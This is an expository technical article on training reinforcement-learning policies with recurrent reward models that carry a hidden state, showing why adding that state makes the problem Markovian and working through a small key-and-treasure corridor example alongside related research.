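# Training a policy on a reward model that has memory

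## Rewards that depend on history and reward models that carry memory

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. For a task such as a backflip, the rule is hard to write down, so researchers train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human or synthetic judgements of behaviour and outputs a reward for each step. Most reward models score each step using only what happens at that step. A recurrent reward model also has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that it carries from step to step and that summarises what came before. The same action in the same surroundings can then earn different rewards depending on what came before, and an agent that observes only its surroundings cannot tell these cases apart. The usual remedy is to give the agent the hidden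 state as an extra input.

### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward function. At each time step t, the agent observes the state sₜ, chooses an action aₜ and receives the reward R(sₜ, aₜ). The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend on nothing earlier than the current state and action. The state therefore has to include everything about the past that affects the reward or the next state. For a ball in flight, position and velocity together are enough, but position alone is not, because the ball's next position also depends on its velocity.

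An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in it. The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. This policy is memoryless because it depends only on the current environment state.

The agent's aim is a high return, the total reward from the current step onwards. Many tasks apply a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

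Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. The value function V(s) of a policy is the return that the policy earns on average from state s onwards. The best achievable value, V∗, satisfies the Bellman equation,

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words: the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate V∗ or a close relative of it, such as the action value Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For a discounted MDP with no fixed end, a standard result guarantees that some memoryless policy is optimal. If episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, the best action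 can also depend on how many steps remain.

### Rewards that depend on earlier events

The Bellman equation assumes that the reward depends only on the current state s and action a, so it doesn't cover a reward that depends on what the agent did twenty steps ago. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), argued that such rewards are common, because designers often want to reward behaviour that extends over time. Their non-Markovian reward decision process keeps the transition rule of an MDP but lets the reward depend on the whole history of states and actions.

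Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the reward is non-Markovian. In another example, serving food earns a reward only if the diner has washed their hands and done nothing since to dirty them. Whether the diner's hands are clean can change many times.

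A non-Markovian reward can be any function that assigns a number to every possible history. Because there are infinitely many histories, an arbitrary function of this kind is too large to write down or learn. Gaon and Brafman therefore consider only rewards that a finite automaton can compute. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many internal nodes that reads the history one step at a time. The coffee robot's reward needs only two nodes, one for when an order is outstanding and one for when none is.

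Whether a reward counts as non-Markovian depends on how much the state includes. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) built two toy datasets to show this in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. In the first, each step lists a number and the position of a switch, and the reward is the number if the switch is on and zero otherwise. The second uses the same reward rule but hides the switch's position. Each step instead lists the number and whether someone has just pressed a button that flips the switch, so a learner has to keep track of earlier presses. A network without memory predicted the rewards in the first dataset but failed on the second.

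### A reward model with a hidden state

Earlier reward models mostly assumed that a human judge scores a trajectory by adding up independent scores for its steps. Early and colleagues replace that assumption with a judge whose score for each step can also depend on a hidden state h:

G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The sum runs over all steps of the trajectory, and h starts each episode at a fixed value h₀. The update function δ computes the next hidden state from the old one, the environment state and the action. Within each step, δ first turns hₜ into hₜ₊₁, then R computes the reward using hₜ₊₁, and then the environment moves to sₜ₊₁. An event can therefore affect the reward of the step in which it happens.

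The hidden state may represent a fact about the world that the judge can see but the environment state omits, such as whether a robot has already picked up a tool. It may also represent something in the judge's mind, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

Early and colleagues list several reasons to expect memory in human judgements. One is that order matters. A gymnastics judge scores a routine as a sequence of manoeuvres and can recognise a finished one, though nobody can state exactly where each begins and ends. Another reason is mood, since the owner of an assistant robot may rate the same service differently after a bad morning. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for people who rate the output of language models. They cite neuroscience research on internal states that shape human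 responses, and note that a reader's assessment may swing between opposite sentiments within one text.

When people rate an experience afterwards, they tend to give extra weight to its most intense moment and its last one, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. If a judge's rating is the average of the best moment so far and the latest one, then three moments with pleasantness 2, 5 and 1 produce ratings of 2, 5 and 3. The step rewards are the changes in rating, which are 2, 3 and −2. The last moment gets a negative reward even though it was mildly pleasant, because it lowers the rating. The same three moments in the order 1, 2, 5 would end with a rating of 5. A reward function that scores each moment separately cannot reproduce this, but a reward model whose hidden state stores the best moment so far and the two most recent ratings can.

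Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should maximise a score with such a bias or the score that the person would give without it, but they argue that the reward model has to include the bias either way.

### Fitting a recurrent reward model

The training data in the simplest case are trajectories, each with a single number for its return. Nobody labels individual steps, and nobody labels the hidden state. The model has three unknowns: the reward function R′, the update function δ′ and the starting value h′₀. (The primes mark learned approximations.) For each trajectory the model starts from h′₀, applies δ′ and R′ at every step, and adds up the predicted rewards. Training adjusts all three unknowns to reduce the squared gap between that sum and the label:

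minimise Σᵢ ( Gᵢ − Σₜ R′(sᵢ,ₜ, aᵢ,ₜ, h′ᵢ,ₜ₊₁) )².

The error signal passes back through every update, so an early event that explains a later difference in return can affect δ′. Early and colleagues note that this is a case of multiple instance learning, an established problem in which a label belongs to a bag of items and the learner must work out what each item contributed.

They use an LSTM (long short-term memory) for the recurrent part, a network whose gates control how much of the old vector is kept at each update. They compared several ways of getting rewards from it. An existing design predicts the whole return from the final hidden state, then calculates step rewards as the differences between successive predictions. A second design outputs a reward at each step and sums them. A third also feeds the current state and action directly into the output layers, which leaves the hidden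 state free to represent the past.

The choice matters in their Key task, where an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and earns reward for time in a treasure zone only after visiting a key zone. The training set held 5,000 trajectories of random movement, selected so that enough of them reached the treasure with the key. A model without memory had a mean squared error of 7.76 on returns. The existing design reduced this to 0.36 and the third design to 0.39, practically a tie. On the rewards of single steps, however, the existing design had an error of 0.010, hardly better than the 0.011 of the model without memory, while the third design reached 0.001. A model can thus predict returns well and still credit the wrong steps, which is a problem because the policy learns from the step rewards.

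Many researchers prefer comparisons to numerical labels, since people find it easier to pick the better of two clips than to put a number on one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) and *VARP* (2025) both use the standard recipe, the Bradley-Terry model. It turns the summed rewards of two clips A and B into a probability that the judge prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σ r_A) / ( exp(Σ r_A) + exp(Σ r_B) ).

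If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the choices people made. Both papers define the reward on the current state and action only, but the formula depends only on the two sums, so a recurrent model also works. It runs over each clip from h′₀ and adds up its outputs. Clips from the middle of an episode require care, because if the key was collected before the clip begins, that information is unavailable to both the model and a judge who sees only the clip.

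The evidence that this works comes from synthetic judges. Early and colleagues took their labels from a program with access to the true rule and left pairwise comparisons to future work. They also tested noisy labels by swapping returns between trajectories. On almost every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before their best model did as badly as the memoryless one did with perfect labels. *RLAF* (2025) learns non-Markovian rewards from comparisons of trajectory segments, but an automaton supplies the preferences. Neither set of experiments tests how well a recurrent model would recover the moods and biases of real people.

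### The hidden state only watches

In Early and colleagues' model, past states and actions may change the hidden state, but the hidden state must not influence what the environment does next. They describe the hidden state as a second system that "spectates" on events without intervening. In the notation above, the transition rule P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) contains no h.

A gymnastics judge meets this watching-only condition, because the judge's opinion of the first half of a routine has no direct effect on how the gymnast moves in the second. The assistant robot, one of the paper's own examples, is a harder case. If a bad mood only lowers the owner's ratings, the condition holds. If it also makes the owner slam doors or send the robot out of the room, the mood directly affects the environment and the model no longer applies. The agent may still use h to choose its actions, because h then affects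 later states only through the action, which the transition rule already takes into account.

Without the condition, the task would be an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the full state and the hidden part helps determine what happens next. For example, a robot with a poor camera has to estimate its position from a series of unreliable readings, and the best it can generally do is maintain a probability for each possible position. The watching-only case is easier because the agent's current observation and action already determine the probabilities of its next observation, and only the reward depends on something hidden. Since δ is deterministic and its inputs are all visible, anyone who has the reward model can also compute h exactly.

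Kausik and colleagues study a broader class of problems with the same division between Markovian transitions over observed states and rewards that depend on an unobserved internal state. The internal state can be random and depend on the entire history, although their main guarantees assume it is deterministic. They argue that results for POMDPs do not simply carry over to this class. An unknown reward adds a further difficulty, because S states, A actions and H steps can produce on the order of (SA)ᴴ different histories, and in the worst case each might have its own reward. A compact hidden state with a simple update function rules out that worst case.

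### A corridor with a key and a treasure

A small version of the Key task serves as an example from here on. It has three cells in a row: K, which holds a key; S, the start; and T, which holds a treasure.

K – S – T

An episode has six time steps, t = 0 to 5, and begins in S. The agent moves left or right at each step, and every move succeeds unless a wall blocks it, in which case the agent stays where it is. The reward is 1 for each step spent in T if the agent has already visited K, and 0 for every other step. There is no discount, so the return is the sum of the six rewards.

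The environment state is only the agent's cell. The hidden state is one number recording whether the agent holds the key. It starts at h₀ = 0, and the update function sets it to 1 when the agent is in K and otherwise leaves it unchanged. We assume that a reward model has learned these rules perfectly. The watching-only condition holds because the key doesn't affect how the agent moves. The condition would fail if a locked door between S and T opened only for an agent with the key.

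Here is one possible episode, chosen to show the rules at work and not because it is a good one:

| Step t | Cell sₜ | hₜ | hₜ₊₁ | Reward | Action aₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 0 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 1 | T | 0 | 0 | 0 | left |
| 2 | S | 0 | 0 | 0 | left |
| 3 | K | 0 | 1 | 0 | right |
| 4 | S | 1 | 1 | 0 | right |
| 5 | T | 1 | 1 | 1 | right |

The return is 1. The final action comes after the last reward and cannot change it. The agent is in cell T at both step 1 and step 5, but the reward is 0 at step 1 and 1 at step 5. The two visits differ only in the hidden state, which a memoryless policy does not take as input.

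## Why adding the hidden state makes the problem Markovian again

If the agent's state is the pair (sₜ, hₜ) instead of sₜ alone, the reward and the next pair depend only on the current pair and the action. The task is then an MDP again, so the usual algorithms apply. Researchers call this MDP the product MDP and the pair the augmented state.

### The proof

Take any history of states and actions up to step t, and suppose the agent now chooses aₜ. The reward model outputs R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), and hₜ₊₁ is δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ). Substituting one into the other gives

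rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)).

The right-hand side contains only sₜ, hₜ and aₜ, so earlier events can affect the reward only through hₜ.

For the transition, the environment draws the next state with probability P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ), whatever happened before, because the hidden state only watches. The update function then leaves nothing to chance. Given the whole history, the probability that the next pair is (s′, h′) is therefore

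P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) if h′ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ), and 0 otherwise.

This too depends only on the current pair and the action, which completes the proof. The Bellman equation of the product MDP is

V∗(s, h) = maxₐ [ R(s, a, h′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′, h′) ], where h′ = δ(h, s, a).

The sum runs over the next environment states only. For a given action, h′ is the same in every term.

The standard result for discounted MDPs now guarantees an optimal policy of the form π(a | s, h), which depends only on the current pair. No policy that uses the full history of the episode can do better. The history determines h, so such a policy is also a policy for the product MDP, where it visits the same states with the same probabilities and earns the same rewards. The standard result guarantees that π is at least as good as any policy for the product MDP, including those that use the full history.

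The proof uses the watching-only condition to keep h out of the environment's transition rule. If a locked door opened only for an agent with the key, the rule would be P(s′ | s, h, a), and the pair (s, h) would still be Markovian because it includes h. If a watching-only hidden state tracks the key incorrectly, the agent gets wrong rewards but can still predict its own movements from the cell and the action. With the locked door, the same error would also leave the agent unable to predict whether the door opens.

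### Solving the corridor

The corridor has six steps and no discount, so the calculation works backwards from the end. Let Vₙ(s, h) be the best return with n steps left, counting the current one. With no steps left the value is 0, and each further row follows from the one before:

Vₙ(s, h) = maxₐ [ R(s, a, h′) + Vₙ₋₁(s′, h′) ].

| Steps left | (K, 0) | (S, 0) | (T, 0) | (K, 1) | (S, 1) | (T, 1) |
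|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

An agent in T with the key earns 1 at every remaining step by pushing against the wall, which explains the last column. From S with the key, it needs one step to reach T, so it earns 1 less. The episode starts in (S, 0) with six steps left. Moving either way leaves five steps. Moving left leads to (K, 0), which is then worth 3, and moving right leads to (T, 0), which is then worth 1. The agent should therefore move left, and the value of the starting state is 3.

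The best policy is to go right in K or anywhere with the key, and left otherwise. The agent moves left, right and right, then stays in T by pushing against the wall. Its rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, for a return of 3. No policy can do better, because the agent cannot reach T with the key before step 3.

The episode has a fixed length, but this rule happens to work in the corridor without depending on the number of steps left. Suppose each step in T also gave a reward of 0.1 to an agent without the key. With four steps left in S, fetching the key would still be best, since it would return 1 and going straight to T would return 0.3. With three steps left, the agent would not have time to use the key, so going straight to T would be best, with a return of 0.2. The best action in (S, 0) would then depend on the number of steps left, and the policy would need that number as an input alongside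 s and h.

### From temporal logic to reward machines

The product construction is older than learned reward models. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) wrote rewards as formulas of temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the agent has visited K at some point". They gave an algorithm that turns a task with such rewards into an equivalent MDP whose states record the relevant history. Thiébaux and colleagues (2006) implemented several methods of this kind in one planning system and compared them.

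Later work replaced the formulas with automata. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, credit Brafman and colleagues (2018) with reducing the problem to an MDP whose states are pairs (s, q), where q is the automaton's current node. Toro Icarte and colleagues used the same construction for their reward machines, which are finite automata whose transitions output rewards. The node q serves as the hidden state, and people usually write the automaton by hand.

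*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) describes a grid world in which the agent has to visit a pickaxe, a patch of lava and a door, in any order. The agent sees a picture of the grid, which shows where it is but not where it has been. An automaton for this task only has to track which of the three places the agent has visited. There are eight possible combinations, so eight nodes are enough however long the episode lasts.

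Trapasso and colleagues point out that an algorithm wastes data if it treats each pair (s, q) as an unrelated state. The environment's transitions depend only on s and a, so experience gathered at one node is valid at all the others. Their algorithm, QR-Max, learns these transitions once and reuses them. Suppose a learner in the corridor needs ten samples of each action in each state. If it treats the six pairs as unrelated, with two actions each, it needs 120 samples. If it learns the movements separately, it needs 60 for the three cells, plus one observation for each of the six combinations of cell and key status, because the key's update is deterministic. If the agent already has the reward model, it can compute δ and needs only the 60.

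Trapasso and colleagues report that QR-Max needed 10 to 100 times fewer samples than standard methods on grid maps with reward machines of increasing complexity. Their guarantees cover small, discrete problems in which the agent can observe the automaton's node. The guarantees don't extend to a neural policy with a continuous hidden vector, although it could exploit the same separation.

### What a summary of the past has to do

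The proof relied on two facts about h. The current values of h, s and a determine the reward, and they also determine the next value of h. Neither fact is specific to neural networks, so any summary of the past with both properties produces a product MDP.

A summary can determine the current reward without holding enough information to be updated. In the corridor, let z be 1 when the agent is in T with the key and 0 otherwise. Then z equals the current reward. But when the agent is in S, z is 0 with or without the key, so z doesn't determine what its value will be when the agent reaches T. A step counter can be updated by adding 1, but it doesn't determine the reward, because its value at step 3 is the same whether or not the agent has collected the key.

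The full history is a Markovian state, because it determines every reward and each step just adds one entry to it. The difficulty is therefore in finding a Markovian state that is also small. A neural network's hidden state is small in that it has a fixed number of components. But those components are real numbers, so two histories that differ only in irrelevant details can still have slightly different hidden vectors, and the policy network has to learn that both require the same action.

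### The smallest sufficient summary

Two histories that end in the same environment state are equivalent if every further sequence of actions and states earns the same rewards after one as after the other. The smallest sufficient summary records only which group of equivalent histories the agent's history belongs to.

This summary determines the reward, because equivalent histories give the same reward for any one-step continuation. It can also be updated at each step, and in this case the update may use the next state as well as the action. If the same action and next state extend two equivalent histories, the extended histories are also equivalent, because any difference in their later rewards would have been a difference between the original histories.

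No smaller summary works. If any other summary with both properties has the same value after two histories that end in the same state, then the next reward and the summary's updated value are also the same after both, and so on for every later step. The two histories are therefore equivalent. Another summary may split a group of equivalent histories into several values, but it can never merge two groups.

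In the corridor, this definition merges (K, 0) and (K, 1). Their columns are identical because an agent in K leaves with the key whether or not it arrived with one. The six pairs therefore need only five groups. At the last step, the two pairs for S also merge, because no reward can be earned after that.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) develops the same idea for a more general kind of preference. The decision maker consumes something in each of a fixed number of periods, and past consumption can change both its tastes and its attitude to risk. For example, a habit can make the same meal less satisfying than it used to be. The value of a plan need not be a sum of rewards. Haskell treats two histories as equivalent if they end in the same physical state, give every future plan the same value, and remain equivalent after any shared next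 step. He has to state the last condition separately because he compares the values of whole plans, and equal values now do not guarantee equal values after the next step.

Under Haskell's assumptions, this grouping is enough to evaluate the preferences step by step, and any other memory that works contains at least as much information. He also derives a Bellman equation for the reduced state and proves that the resulting policy is optimal among all policies that may use the full history.

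One of his conditions is easy to overlook: the actions available to the agent must depend only on the reduced state. If the corridor's rules allowed only two left moves per episode, two histories could have the same rewards throughout but leave the agent with different moves available. The state would then also have to include the number of left moves already made.

A learned hidden state will usually hold more information than the minimum. When Early and colleagues plotted the hidden vectors of their best model on the Key task, the points where the agent had the key were separate from those where it didn't. The points also formed subgroups by horizontal position, which reflected the agent's two possible starting areas. Position is already part of the environment state, so the hidden vector repeats it. The proof still holds with this extra information.

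Equivalence can be stricter than good decisions require. Under the peak-end rule described earlier, each reward is the change in the judge's rating, so a summary has to contain both the best moment so far and the last rating. But the last rating affects only the next reward, and it lowers that reward by the same amount whatever the agent does, so the agent can ignore it when choosing an action. The best moment still matters because it determines how much another good moment would add.

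### A test case with two components

In some tasks an agent gets several attempts and only the best one counts. Developers often evaluate language models this way on programming and mathematics, and call the metric max@k, where k is the number of attempts. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) examines what an agent has to remember in such a task. The reward for each step is Markovian, but the final score depends on all the attempts, so a policy that ignores earlier attempts is generally not optimal.

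Along with the environment state and the position within the attempts, two numbers are provably enough: M, the best return of any finished attempt, and G, the return so far in the current attempt. The pair passes both tests for a summary. After each step, G grows by the new reward. At the end of an attempt, M becomes the larger of M and G, and G returns to 0. The score is the value of M after the last attempt.

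Their proof that both numbers matter uses a task with two attempts. Each attempt starts with a coin flip that gives the agent 0 or 1. The agent then chooses between a safe action, which adds ½, and a risky one, which adds 1 with probability ¼ and otherwise nothing. Suppose the agent plays safe in the first attempt, so that M is 0.5 or 1.5. In the second attempt, the expected final scores are:

| M | G before the choice | Safe | Risky |
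|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.625 |

With M = 0.5, the agent should take the risk if G is 0 and play safe if G is 1. If G is 1 but M is 1.5, it should take the risk, because a failed gamble then loses no reward. The four rows are equally likely, and choosing the better action in each gives an average of 42/32, or about 1.31.

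An agent that sees M but not G must take the same action in both rows that share a value of M, and its best average is 41/32. For an agent that sees G but not M, Poiani and colleagues prove only that the average is below 42/32. Checking every possible rule shows that its best average is also 41/32, only about 2% below 42/32. In another family of tasks, they show that using the history can raise the expected score by about 24% when there are many attempts.

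Both numbers are needed in this example, but the pair (M, G) is still not the smallest summary. If the first attempt scored 2, the highest possible return, the second attempt cannot improve on it. G then no longer matters, so every situation with M = 2 could share one value.

Planning can still be hard with only two components. If the rewards of successive steps can be ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, G can take exponentially many values, and Poiani and colleagues prove that exact planning is computationally hard. Rounding mostly solves this. If the planner rounds each reward to a grid with spacing κ, its policy loses at most 2κH in expected score, where H is the number of steps in an attempt. So a slightly inaccurate summary can be good enough, at least when small errors in it have small effects on the score.

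### An LSTM carries two vectors

In the mathematics, h stands for everything that the reward model carries from one step to the next. Programming libraries use the term "hidden state" more narrowly. An LSTM carries two vectors, a cell vector c and an output vector, and it is the output vector that libraries call the hidden state. At each step the network computes

c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ g and output′ = o ⊙ tanh(c′),

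where ⊙ multiplies the vectors component by component. The vector g holds new content, and the gates f, i and o, with values between 0 and 1, control how much the network keeps, adds and shows. The network computes g and all three gates from the current input and the previous output vector. The next step therefore needs both c and the output vector, and the output vector alone may not be updatable.

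Suppose an LSTM in the corridor stores the key in its cell vector c and opens its output gate only when the agent is in T. This LSTM can predict the rewards well. But when the agent leaves K, the output is 0, just as it would be without the key. A policy that reads only the output vector therefore receives the same input in S before and after the agent collects the key, even though the cell vector differs. Giving the policy both vectors fixes this but makes its input longer.

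Early and colleagues describe the policy's extra input only as the LSTM hidden state and do not mention the cell vector. Their plots separate key from no key, which suggests that the output vector carried the necessary information in that task, but the training objective does not require it to. A network with several LSTM layers has a pair of vectors for each layer, and h includes all of them. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, has only one vector per layer, so there is no separate cell vector to leave out.

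### A transformer's state is its window

Transformers compare the items in a sequence directly instead of passing a vector from step to step, so Early and colleagues considered them an unnatural fit for non-Markovian reward modelling. But if a transformer reward model scores each step from the last w steps, the w − 1 earlier states and actions in that window still serve as its hidden state. Each update drops the oldest step and adds the newest one.

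A policy that reads this window together with the current environment state satisfies the conditions of the proof, but its input is larger. With 3 cells, 2 actions and a window of five steps, there are up to 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations for the four earlier steps, although many of them involve impossible moves. The corridor needs only one bit. Some implementations keep intermediate results in a cache instead of recomputing the window at each step. Information from before the window can then survive in the cache, so the hidden state is the cache rather than the window.

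The window also limits the rewards that the model can express. In the best corridor episode, the agent collects the key at step 1 and stands in T at steps 3, 4 and 5. When the model scores step 3, a three-step window covers steps 1 to 3, which include the visit to K. At step 4, the window no longer includes that visit, so the model can't detect that the agent has the key.

### The memory must come from before the action

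The policy has to read hₜ when it chooses aₜ. It cannot read hₜ₊₁ yet, because the update function that computes hₜ₊₁ takes aₜ as an input. The policy receives hₜ₊₁ at the next step, together with sₜ₊₁.

Early and colleagues describe a different order. In their diagram of the training loop, the agent receives sₜ together with h′ₜ₊₁, the hidden state after the update. Read literally, this is circular for a model that takes the action as an input, because the agent would need h′ₜ₊₁ to choose the action that h′ₜ₊₁ depends on. Passing the updated hidden state with the next environment state instead avoids the problem. The slip would be harmless in the corridor, where the key's update depends only on the cell, so the agent could compute it on arrival.

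Reward-machine papers often use a different convention. In the version that Trapasso and colleagues use, the automaton reads each new environment state as soon as the agent reaches it. The node q therefore already reflects the current state, and in the corridor the agent would have the key from the moment it entered K. The pair is Markovian under both conventions, but code that mixes them will be off by one step.

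It is easy to pair sₜ with hₜ₊₁ in the training data by mistake. The input may then reveal the action the agent is supposed to choose, which would make the learned value estimates unreliable when the policy has to act without that information.

A memory that arrives one step late is also harmful. If the optimal corridor policy reads hₜ₋₁ instead of hₜ, the agent collects the key at step 1 and returns to S at step 2, but its input still shows no key, so it goes back to K. It reaches T at step 5 and earns 1 instead of 3.

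The code also has to reset the hidden state to its starting value at the beginning of each episode. Otherwise, the second corridor episode begins with h = 1, and the reward model gives reward for treasure without a key.

### The learned reward and the human's reward

With a trained reward model, the functions in the proof are the learned ones, R′ and δ′. The environment state and learned hidden state together are Markovian for the reward that the model outputs, whatever the model's weights are. This holds even if the model has not captured what the human judge cares about.

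The product MDP is guaranteed to be Markovian only with respect to the learned reward, which cannot depend on past information that the model's hidden state does not retain. This is consistent with Umili and colleagues' observation that recurrent networks are not guaranteed to extract Markovian features from a sequence. Their observation concerns the true task, where the reward may depend on something the network failed to store.

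Suppose a reward model for the corridor gives 0.5 for every step in T, whether or not the agent has the key. The product MDP is still Markovian. Its optimal policy goes right at once and stays in T for five steps, for a return of 2.5 under the model. Fetching the key first would give only 1.5. Under the true rule, the optimal policy's return is 0. Giving the policy the hidden state lets it maximize the reward model's output, so any mistake in the reward model carries over to the policy's behaviour.

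## What a policy loses when it cannot see the hidden state

A policy loses nothing by ignoring the hidden state when the reward depends on the past but the best action does not. In the corridor, the best action does depend on the past, and a memoryless policy earns less than a third of the best return. Q-learning earns even less.

### History-dependent rewards that need no memory

Suppose a reward model adds a bonus to an ordinary Markovian reward rₜ. The bonus comes from a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each value of the hidden state:

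r′ₜ = rₜ + γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ).

The new reward is non-Markovian because h depends on earlier events. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(h₁) − Φ(h₀)] + γ[γΦ(h₂) − Φ(h₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(hₙ) − Φ(hₙ₋₁)].

Every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is γⁿΦ(hₙ) − Φ(h₀). If the potential is set to zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(h₀) remains, which is the same for every policy and so doesn't change their ranking. In a discounted task with no end, γⁿΦ(hₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, as long as Φ is bounded.

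Whether the agent needs memory can depend on the reward at the end of the episode. Suppose we change the corridor so that each step in T gives a reward of 0.5 with or without the key. The reward model also adds 2 when the agent first reaches K and subtracts that 2 at the end of the episode. Going straight to T gives a total reward of 2.5, and going by way of K gives 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5, so the agent should go right and needs no memory. If the reward model never subtracted the 2, the detour would give 3.5, and the agent would have to remember whether it had already visited K. Rewards under the peak-end rule also telescope, but they add up to the judge's final rating, which depends on the whole experience.

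Delaying rewards is another harmless kind of dependence on the past. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* that two tasks with the same transitions have the same optimal policies if every policy earns the same expected return in both. This result covers a reward model that gives the reward for each step k steps late and gives any remaining rewards at the end. With a discount factor γ, a reward delayed by k steps must be multiplied by 1/γᵏ to offset the extra discounting. The policy can act well without a memory, even though the reward model needs one to delay rewards.

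In one experiment, the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 at each step and has to name which of eight equal intervals contains it. The agents were trained on delayed rewards with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. Longer delays lowered the agents' scores, but networks with memory did no better than one without.

Sometimes the environment state already reveals the relevant history. If the corridor's cells were in the order S – K – T, no agent could reach T without passing through K. The reward would still formally depend on an earlier visit to K, but the policy "always go right" would earn the maximum of 4. Similarly, a robot doesn't need to remember picking up a tool if its camera shows the tool in its gripper.

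If the starting state, the environment and the update function are all deterministic, the best sequence of actions can be worked out in advance, and the policy needs no memory beyond a count of its steps. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example with an endless row of cells, many of which look alike to the agent. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the first cell. An agent that counts its steps always knows which cell it is in and gets a discounted return of 10 with γ = 0.9. The best deterministic policy that sees only the current observation gets 4.022.

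The clock can restart after a fixed number of steps. Sinha and colleagues also searched for the best policies that repeat in this way. The best policy with a three-step cycle earned 7.479, and the best with a nine-step cycle earned 9.607. The best with a four-step cycle earned only 6.184, less than with three steps, because a rule that repeats every three steps usually doesn't also repeat every four.

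### When two histories demand different actions

A deterministic memoryless policy is optimal exactly when, every time it reaches a state, its action is optimal for the current hidden state and time step. If no memoryless policy meets this condition, the policy needs more information than the environment state to act optimally. This typically happens because optimal play can reach the same state through two histories that require different actions.

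In the corridor this happens in S. The optimal agent starts there without the key and has to go left, then returns at step 2 with the key and has to go right. The correct action in T also depends on whether the agent has the key, but this causes no trouble because the optimal agent never reaches T without it.

A deterministic memoryless policy has to make the same move every time it is in S. If it goes left, it never reaches T, and if it goes right, it never reaches K, so its return is 0 either way.

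A memoryless policy can do better by choosing at random. Let it go left from S with probability p, and always go right from K and T. To earn anything, it must go left at step 0, which happens with probability p, and it is then back in S at step 2 with the key. With probability 1 − p it now goes right and earns 3. With probability p it goes left again and is back in S at step 4, where it has one more chance to go right, for a return of 1. The expected return is

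p[3(1 − p) + p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)(3 + p).

This reaches a maximum of about 0.88 at p ≈ 0.54, compared with 3 for the policy that sees the key. Leaving T at random as well doesn't raise the maximum.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) makes the general point that when an agent cannot see the full state, the best memoryless policy may have to be stochastic. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any stochastic one. The corridor requires one left move and one right move from S, but a memoryless policy uses the same probabilities at every visit to S, so it can make both moves only by choosing at random.

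### How far a clock helps

A policy that sees the cell and the time step can go left from S at step 0 and right at step 2, and earn the full 3. Randomness no longer helps, because the policy visits each combination of cell and time at most once per episode. Its return therefore changes linearly with each action probability and is highest when that probability is 0 or 1.

The clock is less reliable if moves can fail. Suppose each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the agent where it is. A policy that sees the key then earns 2.668 on average, and the best policy with a clock earns 2.661. The loss is tiny because the agent's cell and the time are still nearly enough to tell whether it has the key. For example, an agent in S at step 2 has the key unless its first two moves both failed, which happens in one episode in a hundred.

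The loss is larger when the start is random. Suppose every move succeeds again, but a coin flip places the agent in K or T at step 0. With the key as an input, the agent earns 4 from K and 2 from T, an average of 3. The best episodes from K and T both pass through S at step 1, one with the key and one without, so a policy with a clock must give up at least one of them.

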